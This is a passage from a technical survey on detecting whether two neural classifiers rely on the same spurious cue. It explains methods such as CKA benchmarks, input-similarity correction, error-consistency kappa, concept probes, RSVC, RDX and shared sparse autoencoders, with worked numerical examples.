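which is 1 for two classes, 0.25 for three and about 0.01 for ten.

These tests cover only the cues we change. If the triangles also have a watermark and we leave it in place, a classifier that relies on the watermark will score 100% in every row, just like a shape classifier. Careless editing can also add a cue. If we cut out and paste only the cows, the edge of the cut-out predicts "cow".

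### A benchmark with random cues

Klabunde and colleagues used randomised cues for the shortcut test in their ReSi benchmark. They planted an artificial cue in the training data and varied how often it matched the label. Three of their set-ups were:

| Task | Network | Planted cue | Matching cues in the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs in a network of related Flickr photographs | GraphSAGE | a code for the label, added to the photograph's description | 0%, 50%, 100% |
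| Classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative | BERT | an extra token at the start of the sentence | 55.8%, 88.9%, 100% |
| Classify ImageNet photographs into 100 classes | ResNet18 | a small coloured dot in a random place | 0%, 75%, 100% |

In the graph and image tasks, 0% means that the cue was random. The lowest share for film reviews is 55.8%, the frequency of the more common label, because with only two labels, a token that is always wrong predicts the correct label as reliably as one that is always right.

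Each group had five networks that differed in their random seeds. Klabunde and colleagues ran all 15 on the same test inputs, which had random cues, and compared their last hidden layers. A good measure should give higher scores to two networks from the same group than to two from different groups. To test a measure, they sorted all pairs from most to least similar and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every other pair.

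A measure that sorts the pairs at random scores about as much as the share of same-group pairs. Fifteen networks form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. Each group of five contains 10 pairs, so 30 of the 105 are same-group pairs, and the chance level is 30/105, or 0.29. (With two groups it would be 20/45, or 0.44.)

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
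| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

To compute Jaccard similarity, we list an input's 10 nearest neighbours in each network, then divide the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. We average this ratio over all inputs.

The 0.38 for language is very low, since even a measure that could not distinguish the two groups with the stronger cues, but separated both from the third group, would score about 0.55. However, the detailed results suggest that the low score is due more to BERT than to text. On the film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 for BERT, 0.58 for the related model ALBERT and 0.87 for SmolLM2, a newer and larger language model. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.59, 0.63 and 0.94 respectively.

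One likely reason is that Klabunde and colleagues started the BERT networks from different pretrained models, but started all the ALBERT networks from one pretrained model and all the SmolLM2 networks from another. Two BERT networks in the same group therefore differ in many ways unrelated to the cue. The number of labels may matter too, since all three models scored higher on the second task, which has three labels instead of two. Klabunde and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so both explanations are guesses.

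The perfect score for graphs also depends on the network. On the same Flickr data, CKA scored 0.28 for GCN and 0.33 for GAT, two other designs of graph network. GraphSAGE was particularly sensitive to the cue, so the groups may have differed less in the other designs. But Jaccard similarity separated the GCN groups perfectly, so their representations did differ, and CKA failed to detect it. Overall rankings also do not help much in choosing a measure for this purpose. CKA ranked first for language when averaged over all six of the benchmark's tests.

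Klabunde and colleagues kept only groups with clearly different accuracy on inputs with random cues. For BERT, accuracy therefore showed a difference in cue use that CKA mostly did not detect. When we know the cue and have labels, accuracy on such inputs seems to be the simpler and more reliable check.

The benchmark tests whether a measure detects that two networks rely on the cue to the same degree, not whether the feature they share is spurious. Two networks trained with perfect cues and two trained with random cues both count as same-group pairs, so an ideal measure gives both pairs a high score. A result of 1.00 also depends only on how the pairs rank. If same-group pairs had CKA scores from 0.81 to 0.85 and all the others from 0.75 to 0.80, the result would be 1.00, but someone with just one pair of classifiers and a score of 0.80 couldn't tell which kind it was.

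### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

What can we do without a known cue to randomise? One proposal is to correct the score for similarities that were already present in the inputs. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this effect by regression. Let K be a network's matrix of similarities between pictures and K₀ the same matrix computed from the pixels. They calculate

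α = Σ K₀,ij K_ij / Σ K₀,ij²

dK = K − αK₀

α is the number for which αK₀ best fits K, and dK is what remains after subtracting αK₀ from K. The method computes dK for both networks and then computes CKA between the two remainders. CKA requires matrices without negative eigenvalues, so the method first removes any that the subtraction has produced. For RSA, it applies the same subtraction to distances and then takes the rank correlation of the remainders.

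To demonstrate the problem, Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order we would expect.

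The correction helped most when Cui and colleagues compared scores across different kinds of data. They trained a multilingual language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and measured how similar each resulting model was to the original. The models trained on languages less like English should have changed more. The rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. But when they used CKA on one set of photographs to predict which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted ones, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. They expect ordinary and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions on a single dataset, which is what we usually use to compare two classifiers for the same label.

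Shared cues are a harder problem for this method, because K₀ contains only similarities that are visible in the pixels. For example, a shape network and a colour network have a CKA of 0.64 on a large test set where colour matches shape in 90% of the pictures. If pixel similarity depends only on brightness, which varies independently of shape and colour, α is 0 for both networks and the score stays at 0.64. If pixel similarity depends equally on brightness and colour, the correction lowers the score to 0.48, still far above the 0 that these networks would get with random colours. If it depends on colour alone, the correction subtracts everything the colour network represents, so the score would be undefined even for two colour classifiers.

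Cui and colleagues also assume that input similarity adds to the network's contribution. More complicated curves didn't fit better when they tested this, but they acknowledge that the assumption may fail in deeper layers, where the correction helped less. Beyond the fourth block of their networks, neither version of CKA distinguished pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. Spurious features matter most in these deep layers, just before the output.

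### CKA on inverted images

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that features that occur together in a picture also inflate similarity scores. Jones's *a better index of similarity* gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most pictures with cat ears also show a tail, so CKA will be high. Subtracting pixel similarity doesn't help, because the ears and the tail are in the same picture.

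Their solution is to compute CKA on images that keep only the features one of the networks represents:

1. Choose a target picture, such as a cat, and a seed picture from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Run both through the first network and record the activations just before its last layer.
3. Adjust the pixels of the seed step by step until its activations are close to the target's.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of pictures, then compute CKA between the two networks on the resulting images.

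Ideally, inverting the tail network produces an image of a toucan with a cat's tail. The tail network responds to it as if it were a cat, but the ear network doesn't, so CKA falls. The method resembles the one used to generate identically represented inputs for stitching, but it starts from a photograph of another class instead of random pixels. Nanda and colleagues independently published nearly the same measure in the same year.

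Jones reports an average CKA of 0.67 for nine network designs trained on ImageNet when the inputs are ordinary photographs, and much lower values when they are inverted images. The scores also depend on which network produced the inverted images, so each pair of networks needs two comparisons.

Taking seeds from the other class causes a problem when there are only two classes. If every triangle is red and every circle is blue, these seeds always have the wrong colour. Inverting the shape network then turns blue circles into blue triangles and red triangles into red circles. This is the conflicting test set from the table above, on which the shape and colour networks have a CKA of 1. With ten classes, the formula given there yields a score of about 0.01. For a "cow" and "no cow" comparison, it would therefore be better to draw the seeds from both classes at random, which randomises the colour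 and lowers CKA to 0.

The low scores on ImageNet are also hard to interpret. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show inverted images from several networks. Those from ordinary networks look almost identical to the seed, so changes that a person can barely see are enough to make the activations match the target's. Only the images from networks trained to resist adversarial examples contained recognisable parts of the target. When the target was a fish, for instance, they included its fins and texture but not the dark background. As in stitching, a low score between two ordinary networks may therefore reflect only that they respond differently to faint pixel patterns.

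Jones and colleagues also found that networks of different designs become more alike as they become more resistant to adversarial examples. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* suggests that resistant networks tend towards a universal set of representations. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022), which calls image inversion expensive, found the same trend by another method. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the experiment with four similarity measures and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with resistance for all three datasets. On ordinary images, it clearly rose only for the full ImageNet dataset, and for the other two datasets the trend was significant only for Jaccard similarity.

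They also compared predictions. On ordinary images, more resistant networks predicted the same class less often, even where their representations had become more similar. On inverted images, the trend reversed for the same networks, with the more resistant ones agreeing more often.

A high score on inverted images, like a high stitching score, still doesn't tell us whether the shared feature is spurious.

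### Agreement on errors

Part of the fall in agreement on ordinary images could have a simple cause. Training networks to resist adversarial examples usually lowers their accuracy, and less accurate classifiers agree less often even if nothing else about them changes. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. Applied to whether two classifiers are right or wrong about the same inputs, it goes by the name "error consistency":

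κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, c_obs is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Kappa is 1 if the classifiers always succeed and fail together, 0 if they do so as often as expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often.

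Suppose two classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the inputs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, which sounds impressive. But c_exp is also 0.82, so κ is 0. On pictures where the cue conflicts with the intended feature, suppose that the accuracy of both falls to 10% and they agree on 98%. Now c_exp is 0.01 + 0.81, again 0.82, and

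κ = (0.98 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.89

The classifiers can agree on 98% of the pictures only if they get almost the same few right. Both are right on 9%, both are wrong on 89%, and each is right on another 1% that the other gets wrong. This could happen if the cue is faint in the same few pictures and both classifiers use the intended feature there instead.

If each classifier instead makes its own random slips, kappa can miss a shared cue completely. Suppose a classifier follows its feature in 90% of the pictures and gives the opposite answer in the other 10%, independently of the other classifier. With two classes, we get:

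| Pair | Conflicting pictures: accuracies | Agreement | κ | Randomised pictures: accuracies | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use shape | 90%, 90% | 82% | 0 | 90%, 90% | 82% | 0 |
| Both use colour | 10%, 10% | 82% | 0 | 50%, 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| One uses each | 90%, 10% | 18% | 0 | 90%, 50% | 50% | 0 |

When colour conflicts with the intended feature in every picture, two classifiers that rely on colour both have low accuracy. That low accuracy explains all their agreement, so kappa subtracts it. If colour is randomised instead, both classifiers do well on pictures where the colour fits the label and badly on the rest, and kappa detects this shared pattern. Kappa doesn't detect a shared intended feature with either kind of picture, so a κ of 0 is no evidence that two classifiers use different features.

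Kappa can also be high without any shared cue, because some images are harder than others. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained variants of an ImageNet classifier that differed in design, training method, random start and other respects. Kappa was around 0.7 for all of them, and changing the architecture made hardly more difference than random rounding differences in the hardware. They also tested 11 very different existing networks, including CLIP and one trained to rely on shape. For 46.0% of the test images, at least ten of the 11 networks were right, and for 11.5%, at least ten were wrong.

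A rough calculation shows how much of κ this could explain. Suppose two classifiers are always right on 46% of the images, always wrong on 11.5%, and each independently right half the time on the remaining 42.5%. Each has an accuracy of 67%, they agree on 79% of the images, and κ is 0.52, even though their errors are unrelated on every image where they could differ.

When Meding and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest images from the test set, kappa fell sharply, in many cases to nearly 0. Some of this fall was inevitable, because they had removed images on which nearly all the networks agreed. But two networks could still have made the same errors on the remaining images, and many pairs didn't. People with no training in machine learning could tell an easy image from a hard one 81% of the time when shown one of each, so difficulty isn't entirely peculiar to the networks.

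Changing the kind of image doesn't solve the problem. Meding and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which convolutional networks had kappas of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on three sets of images unlike their training data. To attribute a high kappa to a cue, we should compare it with kappa on the same pictures when the cue is left as it was in training. If both versions are equally hard, a rise in kappa after randomising the cue is due to the cue.

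Similarity scores do track such behavioural measures to some extent. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including one in which shape and texture indicate different classes. They measured behaviour in ten ways, including kappa. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, matched behaviour best. Linear regression from one network's activations to the other's, a common method in neuroscience, matched it only moderately. However, they trained a new last layer on each network's activations and used that layer's outputs as the behaviour. Their results therefore concern the features a network encodes, which aren't necessarily the ones it uses.

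Kappa also ignores which wrong answer a classifier gives. With ten classes, calling a cat a dog and calling it a ship both count as errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, discussed in the first section, instead counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On pictures with a conflicting cue, we can also check whether that answer is the class the cue points to. If a picture has the shape of class 3 and the colour of class 7, a classifier that relies on colour should answer "7". Two classifiers that choose among the nine wrong classes at random would both answer "7" in only 1/81, or about 1%, of the pictures that both get wrong. If both answer "7" in nearly all of those pictures, they both rely on colour, whatever their kappa.

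## Inspecting which features two classifiers share

We have to know what a cue is before we can randomise it. Scores that work without a known cue don't identify the shared feature, and we can't judge whether the feature is spurious until we know whether it is the cow or the grass. The simplest way to identify it is to look at the pictures.

### What a person sees in an edited image

Cohen and colleagues suggest asking domain experts to inspect the counterfactual images. This would show which features the classifiers share in most of the invented cow pairs. For the shared-cow pair, the edited photograph shows an empty pasture. For the shared-beach, crossed and opposed pairs, it shows the cow standing on sand, so the "cow" classifier relies on the background. The downstream output then shows whether the other classifier responds to the same change. In the crossed case, the auditor would see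 a beach that the "beach" classifier had missed and stop trusting that classifier, instead of concluding that the "cow" classifier doesn't rely on the background.

Visual inspection doesn't help much when an edit changes several things at once. If an edit turns a cow in a pasture into an empty beach, an expert can list both changes but can't tell which of them affected the downstream output. The same problem occurs with real faces. In one edit that lowered the "heavy makeup" output, the lips shrank, and Cohen and colleagues also noticed changes in skin colour, the eyebrows and how far the mouth was open. Some of these changes could be makeup coming off, and others could be spurious features or side effects of the decoder, but an expert can't tell which from the picture.

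Experts can also miss plausible explanations or offer untested ones. When edits lowered the "pointy nose" output, the "rosy cheeks" output often fell as well. Cohen and colleagues could not explain this and thought the correlation was probably spurious, but a makeup artist might have suggested that people who use blush also use makeup to narrow the nose. They found a biological explanation for the mallard with the shrunken nostrils, but it can't be tested from the picture.

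Looking at the edited images also takes a lot of time. One picture per classifier isn't enough, because on two faces that Cohen and colleagues examined closely, the "smiling" classifier responded to the "pointy nose" edit on only one. With 40 classifiers and 400 photographs each, there are 16,000 edited images, which would take about 44 hours to look at for ten seconds each.

### Saliency maps show where, not what

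A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it matters to a classifier's output. Comparing two classifiers' maps is quick and needs no edited images. It works reasonably well if the candidate features are in different places, as a cow and the grass around it are.

Cohen and colleagues made attribution maps for a "pointy nose" classifier and a "big nose" classifier with three standard methods (input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation). All the maps highlighted the nose, although the two classifiers tend to respond to the same edit in opposite ways, so comparing the maps does not reveal this difference.

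Two classifiers can produce the same saliency map even if they respond to a feature in opposite ways. If one output rises with the width of the nose and the other falls at the same rate, their gradients are g and −g, so a map that shows only the size of the gradient is identical for both. Keeping the signs would distinguish these two classifiers, but it wouldn't help when classifiers use different features in the same place. For example, the maps for a classifier that responds to a triangle's colour and one that responds to its shape can both highlight the triangle.

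### Concept directions

Another approach starts with a name and looks for it inside the network. We collect photographs that contain a concept, such as "horse", and photographs that don't, and train a linear probe to separate their representations. If z is a photograph's representation, the probe answers "horse" when

z · v + b > 0

The list of weights v is a direction in the representation that researchers call a concept activation vector. To test whether a classifier uses the concept, we move z slightly along v and check whether the class score rises. The usual summary is the share of photographs for which the score rises.

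We can't directly compare the vectors of two separately trained networks, because their neurons don't correspond. But we can compare how the two probes label the same photographs and how strongly each classifier responds to its own "horse" direction. Matches on both would suggest, but not prove, that the classifiers share the concept of a horse.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show why this is risky. They trained probes for 148 objects on a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, with 50 photographs that contained the object and 50 that didn't. For each object, they then built a second probe that never saw it:

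1. Run the first probe on further photographs without the object.
2. Collect 50 that the probe wrongly labels as containing it. For "horse", these might be empty pastures.
3. Train a new probe to separate these false positives from ordinary photographs without the object.
4. Test both probes on the original task.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes that had never seen the object were right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet".

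Some of this overlap may be harmless. A false positive for "horse" could be a photograph of a donkey, and a probe trained on donkeys would detect horses by features that horses really have. But the second experiment points to the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones and also measured how much of each probe's positive evidence came from inside the object's outline:

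| Probe | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 19% |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |
| Outline, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 23% |

On random backgrounds, the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage over guessing. Even the probes trained on outlines reached only about 60%, so pasted pictures are probably hard for reasons besides spurious features. Still, accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to what a probe detects, because the probes that scored best on them were not the best on random backgrounds.

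Two matching concept directions can therefore be wrong in the same way. Take the cow classifier from earlier, with a cow neuron of ±1 and a grass neuron of ±√10, and suppose the last layer uses only the grass neuron. If every cow in the probe's photographs stands on grass and every photograph without a cow shows sand, the difference between the average activations with and without a cow is (2, 2√10). Scaled to length 1, the "cow" direction is (0.30, 0.95), which is mostly grass. A cow on sand scores 0.30 × 1 − 0.95 × √10, or about −2.7, so the probe classifies it as "no cow".

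Moving along this direction raises the "cow" output for every photograph, because it raises the grass neuron. By this test, the classifier uses the concept "cow" in 100% of cases. A second classifier built the same way gets the same result, and we would conclude that both use cows when neither does. If instead half of the cows in the probe's photographs stand on sand and half of the photographs without cows show grass, the difference between the averages is (2, 0), and moving along it doesn't change either output.

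### Classes that behave alike but mean different things

A shared response is more suspicious if the two labels are barely related. In *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) therefore search all pairs of classes in one network for those whose outputs behave alike but whose meanings are very different.

To measure how alike two outputs behave, they split the test images into ten blocks of 5,000 and pick the image in each block with the highest output for class i. They average the outputs of both classes over these ten images, which gives a pair of numbers r_i, and do the same with the best images for class j. Then

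functional distance = √((1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2)

Suppose each class's output averages 5 on its own best images. If the other class's output averages 0 on those images, the pairs are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the distance is 0.71. If it averages 3, the pairs are (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the distance is 0.24.

The distance in meaning comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy:

semantic distance = 1 − 2 × depth of the closest common ancestor / (depth of i + depth of j)

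Two words at depth 10 have a distance of 0.2 if their closest common ancestor is at depth 8, and 0.7 if it is at depth 3. Because the two distances have different scales, Bykov and colleagues convert each to a percentile among all pairs and subtract:

contrast = percentile of semantic distance − percentile of functional distance

A pair at the 80th percentile in meaning and the 1st in behaviour has a contrast of 0.79.

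Bykov and colleagues manually inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs of class outputs in DenseNet-161, an ImageNet classifier. They attributed 32% to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds and 2.6% to unnatural features such as watermarks. Many of the remaining pairs shared legitimate visual features. For example, "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" both respond to black-and-white patterns. But "diaper" and "rocking chair" behaved alike because many training photographs of rocking chairs have children in them. When they pasted a child onto a picture of a chair, the prediction shifted towards "rocking chair", which is much better evidence that the classifier uses the feature than the contrast score is.

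How many shared cues does the ranking catch? For a check, they used classes already known to respond to Chinese watermarks, which form 231 pairs in DenseNet-161 and 210 in GoogLeNet, out of 499,500 pairs in each. They kept the 2.5% of pairs with the smallest functional distance and ranked these by contrast:

| Pairs inspected | Watermark pairs found, GoogLeNet | Watermark pairs found, DenseNet-161 |
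|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| First 5,000 | 38 | 32 |
| First 10,000 | 52 | 42 |

Inspecting 2% of all pairs finds 25% and 18% of the watermark pairs, far more than random selection would. However, the filter leaves only about 12,500 pairs, so most of this improvement comes from the functional distance rather than the contrast with meaning. The contrast also helps somewhat, since the second 5,000 pairs contain far fewer watermark pairs than the first.

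The method would also miss some of the cases that matter most. "Cow" and "sheep" are close in WordNet, so a cow classifier and a sheep classifier that both rely on grass would get a low contrast. Two cow classifiers from different developers have a semantic distance of 0, so their contrast can't rise noticeably above 0 however many spurious features they share.

### Searching a whole dataset

Neuhaus and colleagues found their 322 spurious ImageNet features by examining each class separately. They started from the class score, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer:

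score of class k = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

The activation of neuron j on image x is φ_j(x), and the neuron's weight for class k is w_kj. The method runs a principal component analysis on the products w_kj φ_j(x) for all training images of the class, which finds the combinations that vary most from image to image. Each component makes its own contribution to the class score. This is an advantage over a probe, which can pick up features that the last layer ignores.

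For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images. To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues showed the training images with the highest values and also generated a picture by starting from plain grey and adjusting the pixels to increase the component's value. Generating the picture requires a network that resists adversarial examples, since an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. A person looked at ten components per class and marked those that showed mainly something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person checked the 337 marked components and rejected 15.

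Some of these features belong to more than one class. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". It also labels some bees on bird feeders "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish such shared features from features that extend a class to pictures where no other class applies, as when the classifier labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird", though the same feature can have both effects.

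Once we have named a feature, we can test any other classifier for it. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the class object. They then measured how well a classifier's class probability separates these photographs from real pictures of the class. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1. The network used for the search averaged 0.630, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet averaged 0.850, and the same design pretrained on a much larger set of classes averaged 0.917. If two classifiers both score low on the bird feeders, we know they share that cue. But the photographs are biased towards common cues, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only those that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled, which would have excluded any cue that only one classifier had picked up.

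They also looked for each spurious component inside other networks. For a given class, they found the direction in the second network whose contribution varied most closely with the component across the training images. When they removed its positive contribution from the class score, the average for VOLO-D5, another ImageNet classifier, rose from 0.882 to 0.907 with no loss of ordinary accuracy, so VOLO-D5 did use some of the matched directions. For a network pretrained on more classes, the average rose only from 0.910 to 0.913, which could mean that the network used the cues less or that the match was poor.

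If a classifier sits on top of a model that represents images and text in the same space, we can look up names directly. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, give each class the representation of its own name as its starting weights. They train the last layer on labelled images and then check which words the weights have moved towards. A language model and WordNet first remove words related to any class. For each remaining word c with representation M(c), the score for class k is

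w_k · M(c) − the lowest w_k' · M(c) of any class k'

On ImageNet, "firemen" ranked high for "fire truck". To test this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. Their classifier labelled all of the first set "peafowl". It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck" and only 5.3% "peafowl", although none of the pictures contained a fire truck.

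They then showed the same pictures to other ImageNet classifiers. All of these had recognised every peafowl in pictures without firemen, but with firemen present, AlexNet recognised 4.6%, ResNet50 30.1% and Swin-B 81.5%. This suggests that the cue comes from ImageNet and that many classifiers share it. But the comparison gives only the accuracy of these classifiers, not how often they answered "fire truck", so some of the errors could come from having a second, more prominent subject in the picture.

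The method also works on text. In a classifier of chest X-ray reports, the phrase "chest examination" counted as evidence for "no finding". Adding the phrase to every report made the classifier recognise 2.1 percentage points more of the healthy cases and 2.2 points fewer of the findings.

### Comparing two networks concept by concept

All of these searches examine one network and then test others for what they found. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare two networks from the start. Their method, RSVC, gives a separate similarity score for each concept, along with pictures that help a person name it. For one class, it works as follows:

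1. Collect the images that either network assigns to the class and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through both networks, which gives representation matrices A₁ and A₂ with one row per patch.
3. Approximate A₁ by a product U₁W₁. Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a concept, and each column of U₁ records how strongly one concept is present in every patch.
4. Look at the patches with the highest values in a column and name the concept.
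5. Train a linear map to predict U₁ from A₂, with a penalty that favours using few neurons.
6. For each concept, correlate the predicted values with the real ones.

A correlation near 1 means the second network also encodes the concept, and one near 0 means a linear map can't recover it from that network. The same procedure is then used to check whether the first network encodes the second network's concepts.

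To test the method on a known spurious feature, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks to recognise bird species in photographs, adding a randomly placed 20-by-20-pixel pink square to some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, so it helped predict the label. For the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it gave no information about the label. Both networks were about 34% accurate on the ordinary test set.

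RSVC was then run on eider pictures that all contained the square. One of the first network's concepts was plainly the pink square, since the patches with the highest values all showed it. The second network's similarity was about 0 for this concept but high for two others. A single score for the whole layer would have averaged these similarities.

RSVC also shows the patches with the largest prediction errors. The map from the second network underestimated values for patches with the square and overestimated them for patches of plain background. Seeing these errors is useful because two networks can have the same top patches for a concept and still respond differently to all the others.

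Every test picture of an eider contained the square, so on whole pictures, anything that identifies an eider would also have predicted the square. Cutting the pictures into patches separates the two, because many patches show part of the bird without the square. But patches can't separate features that occupy the same place. If every triangle is red, so is every piece of a triangle, and a colour network could predict a shape concept perfectly.

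The test shows that RSVC can detect a cue that only one network has learned. Kondapaneni and colleagues didn't compare two networks that had both learned the pink square. By the same reasoning, the similarity between two such networks should be high, and a person could see from the top patches that the shared concept is a pink square and not a bird.

High similarity doesn't mean that both networks use the concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues estimate how much each concept contributes to the decisions of the network it came from. They also replace the concept's values with those predicted from the other network and check whether the first network's predictions change. Both checks test only the first network. As with stitching, the other network may encode the concept without using it, so we would also have to check whether the matching direction affects that network's output.

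Between ordinary ImageNet networks, most concepts had similarities above 0.6. One exception was a ResNet-50 concept for the class "barbell", which responded to hands lifting a barbell. The prediction of this concept from a small vision transformer was too high for weight plates and too low for people, so the transformer doesn't seem to have a separate feature for hands lifting weights.

### Subtracting what two networks have in common

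Networks trained on similar data share most of their concepts, and extracting concepts from each network separately can hide small differences between them. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compared two stages of a network trained to distinguish the digits 3, 5 and 8, an earlier one with 94% accuracy and a later one with 98%. A standard concept method produced nearly the same pictures for both because it displays the clearest examples, and the two stages differed on the unclear ones.

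Their alternative, RDX, looks for pictures that one network groups together and the other doesn't. For each picture i, it ranks all the others by distance in each network. If picture j has rank a in the first network and rank b in the second, the difference is

tanh(γ (a − b) / min(a, b))

where γ controls how quickly the value levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank puts the emphasis on close neighbours. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 gives −100 inside the brackets before multiplying by γ, while a change from 500 to 600 gives only −0.2. RDX then clusters the pictures that are much closer together in the first network and shows a few from each cluster.

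Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on two representations with a known difference. They represented each bird photograph as a list of 112 concept scores, then deleted the score for "spotted wing" from a copy of the list. RDX showed groups of birds with spotted wings for the full list and mixed groups for the shortened one. The standard method showed nearly the same birds for both lists, and its selection was unrelated to spots. But when RDX compared networks with unknown differences, only some of the groups it found corresponded to differences in classification.

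RDX is designed to leave out what the networks have in common, so if both rely on the pink square, the square cancels out. RDX is therefore more useful for finding a cue that only one classifier has learned than for identifying a shared one.

Shared sparse autoencoders do the opposite and describe several networks with one common list of features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active for any input. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one such list for several vision models. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version for two language models, called a crosscoder:

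f(x) = ReLU(E_A a(x) + E_B b(x) + e)

Here a(x) and b(x) are the two models' representations of the same input, E_A and E_B are trained matrices, e is a trained list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two other matrices reconstruct a(x) and b(x) from f(x). A feature counts as shared if it contributes to both reconstructions, and it can be given a tentative name based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

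Some of the agreement between models may come from the method used to compare them. *SPARC* (2025) requires the same features to be active in every model for a given input, and trains each model's features to reconstruct the other models' representations as well as its own. This makes the features easier to compare, but joint activity alone is then no evidence that the models have learned the same thing.

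When input attributes are correlated, an autoencoder can make two different neurons look like one shared feature. Suppose that the training images are all red triangles and blue circles, and that one network has only a shape neuron a (+1 for triangles, −1 for circles) and the other has only a colour neuron b (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The single feature f = ReLU(0.5a + 0.5b) is 1 for red triangles and 0 for blue circles, so 2f − 1 reconstructs both neurons perfectly, and the top images for f are all red triangles. For a blue triangle, a is +1 and b is −1, so f is 0 and the reconstructed shape neuron is −1 instead of +1. This error appears only if someone tests the autoencoder on an image that breaks the correlation between shape and colour.

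## Retraining and recombining classifiers to expose a shared cue

If a "beach" classifier actually responds to cattle, we can miss a cue however carefully we run the comparison. So far we have looked for such flaws by changing or inspecting pictures. We can also intervene on the classifiers by training several reference classifiers for the same label, retraining the classifier we suspect, or mixing two classifiers' outputs until the cue cancels.

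### Five beach classifiers instead of one

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the single reference with several classifiers trained for the same concept on different datasets, so that on average they respond to the right feature. Suppose we have five "beach" classifiers. A sound one has the formula 0.1 + 0.8s, where s is 1 for a beach and 0 for grass. A flawed one has the formula 0.1 + 0.8c, where c is 1 if there is a cow. We use them to check two "cow" classifiers, one that responds only to the background (0.9 − 0.8s) and one that works as intended (0.1 + 0.8c):

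| "Cow" classifier | Flawed "beach" classifiers | Relative changes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the beach | 1 of 5 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Uses the cow | 1 of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Uses the beach | 5 of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the cow | 5 of 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

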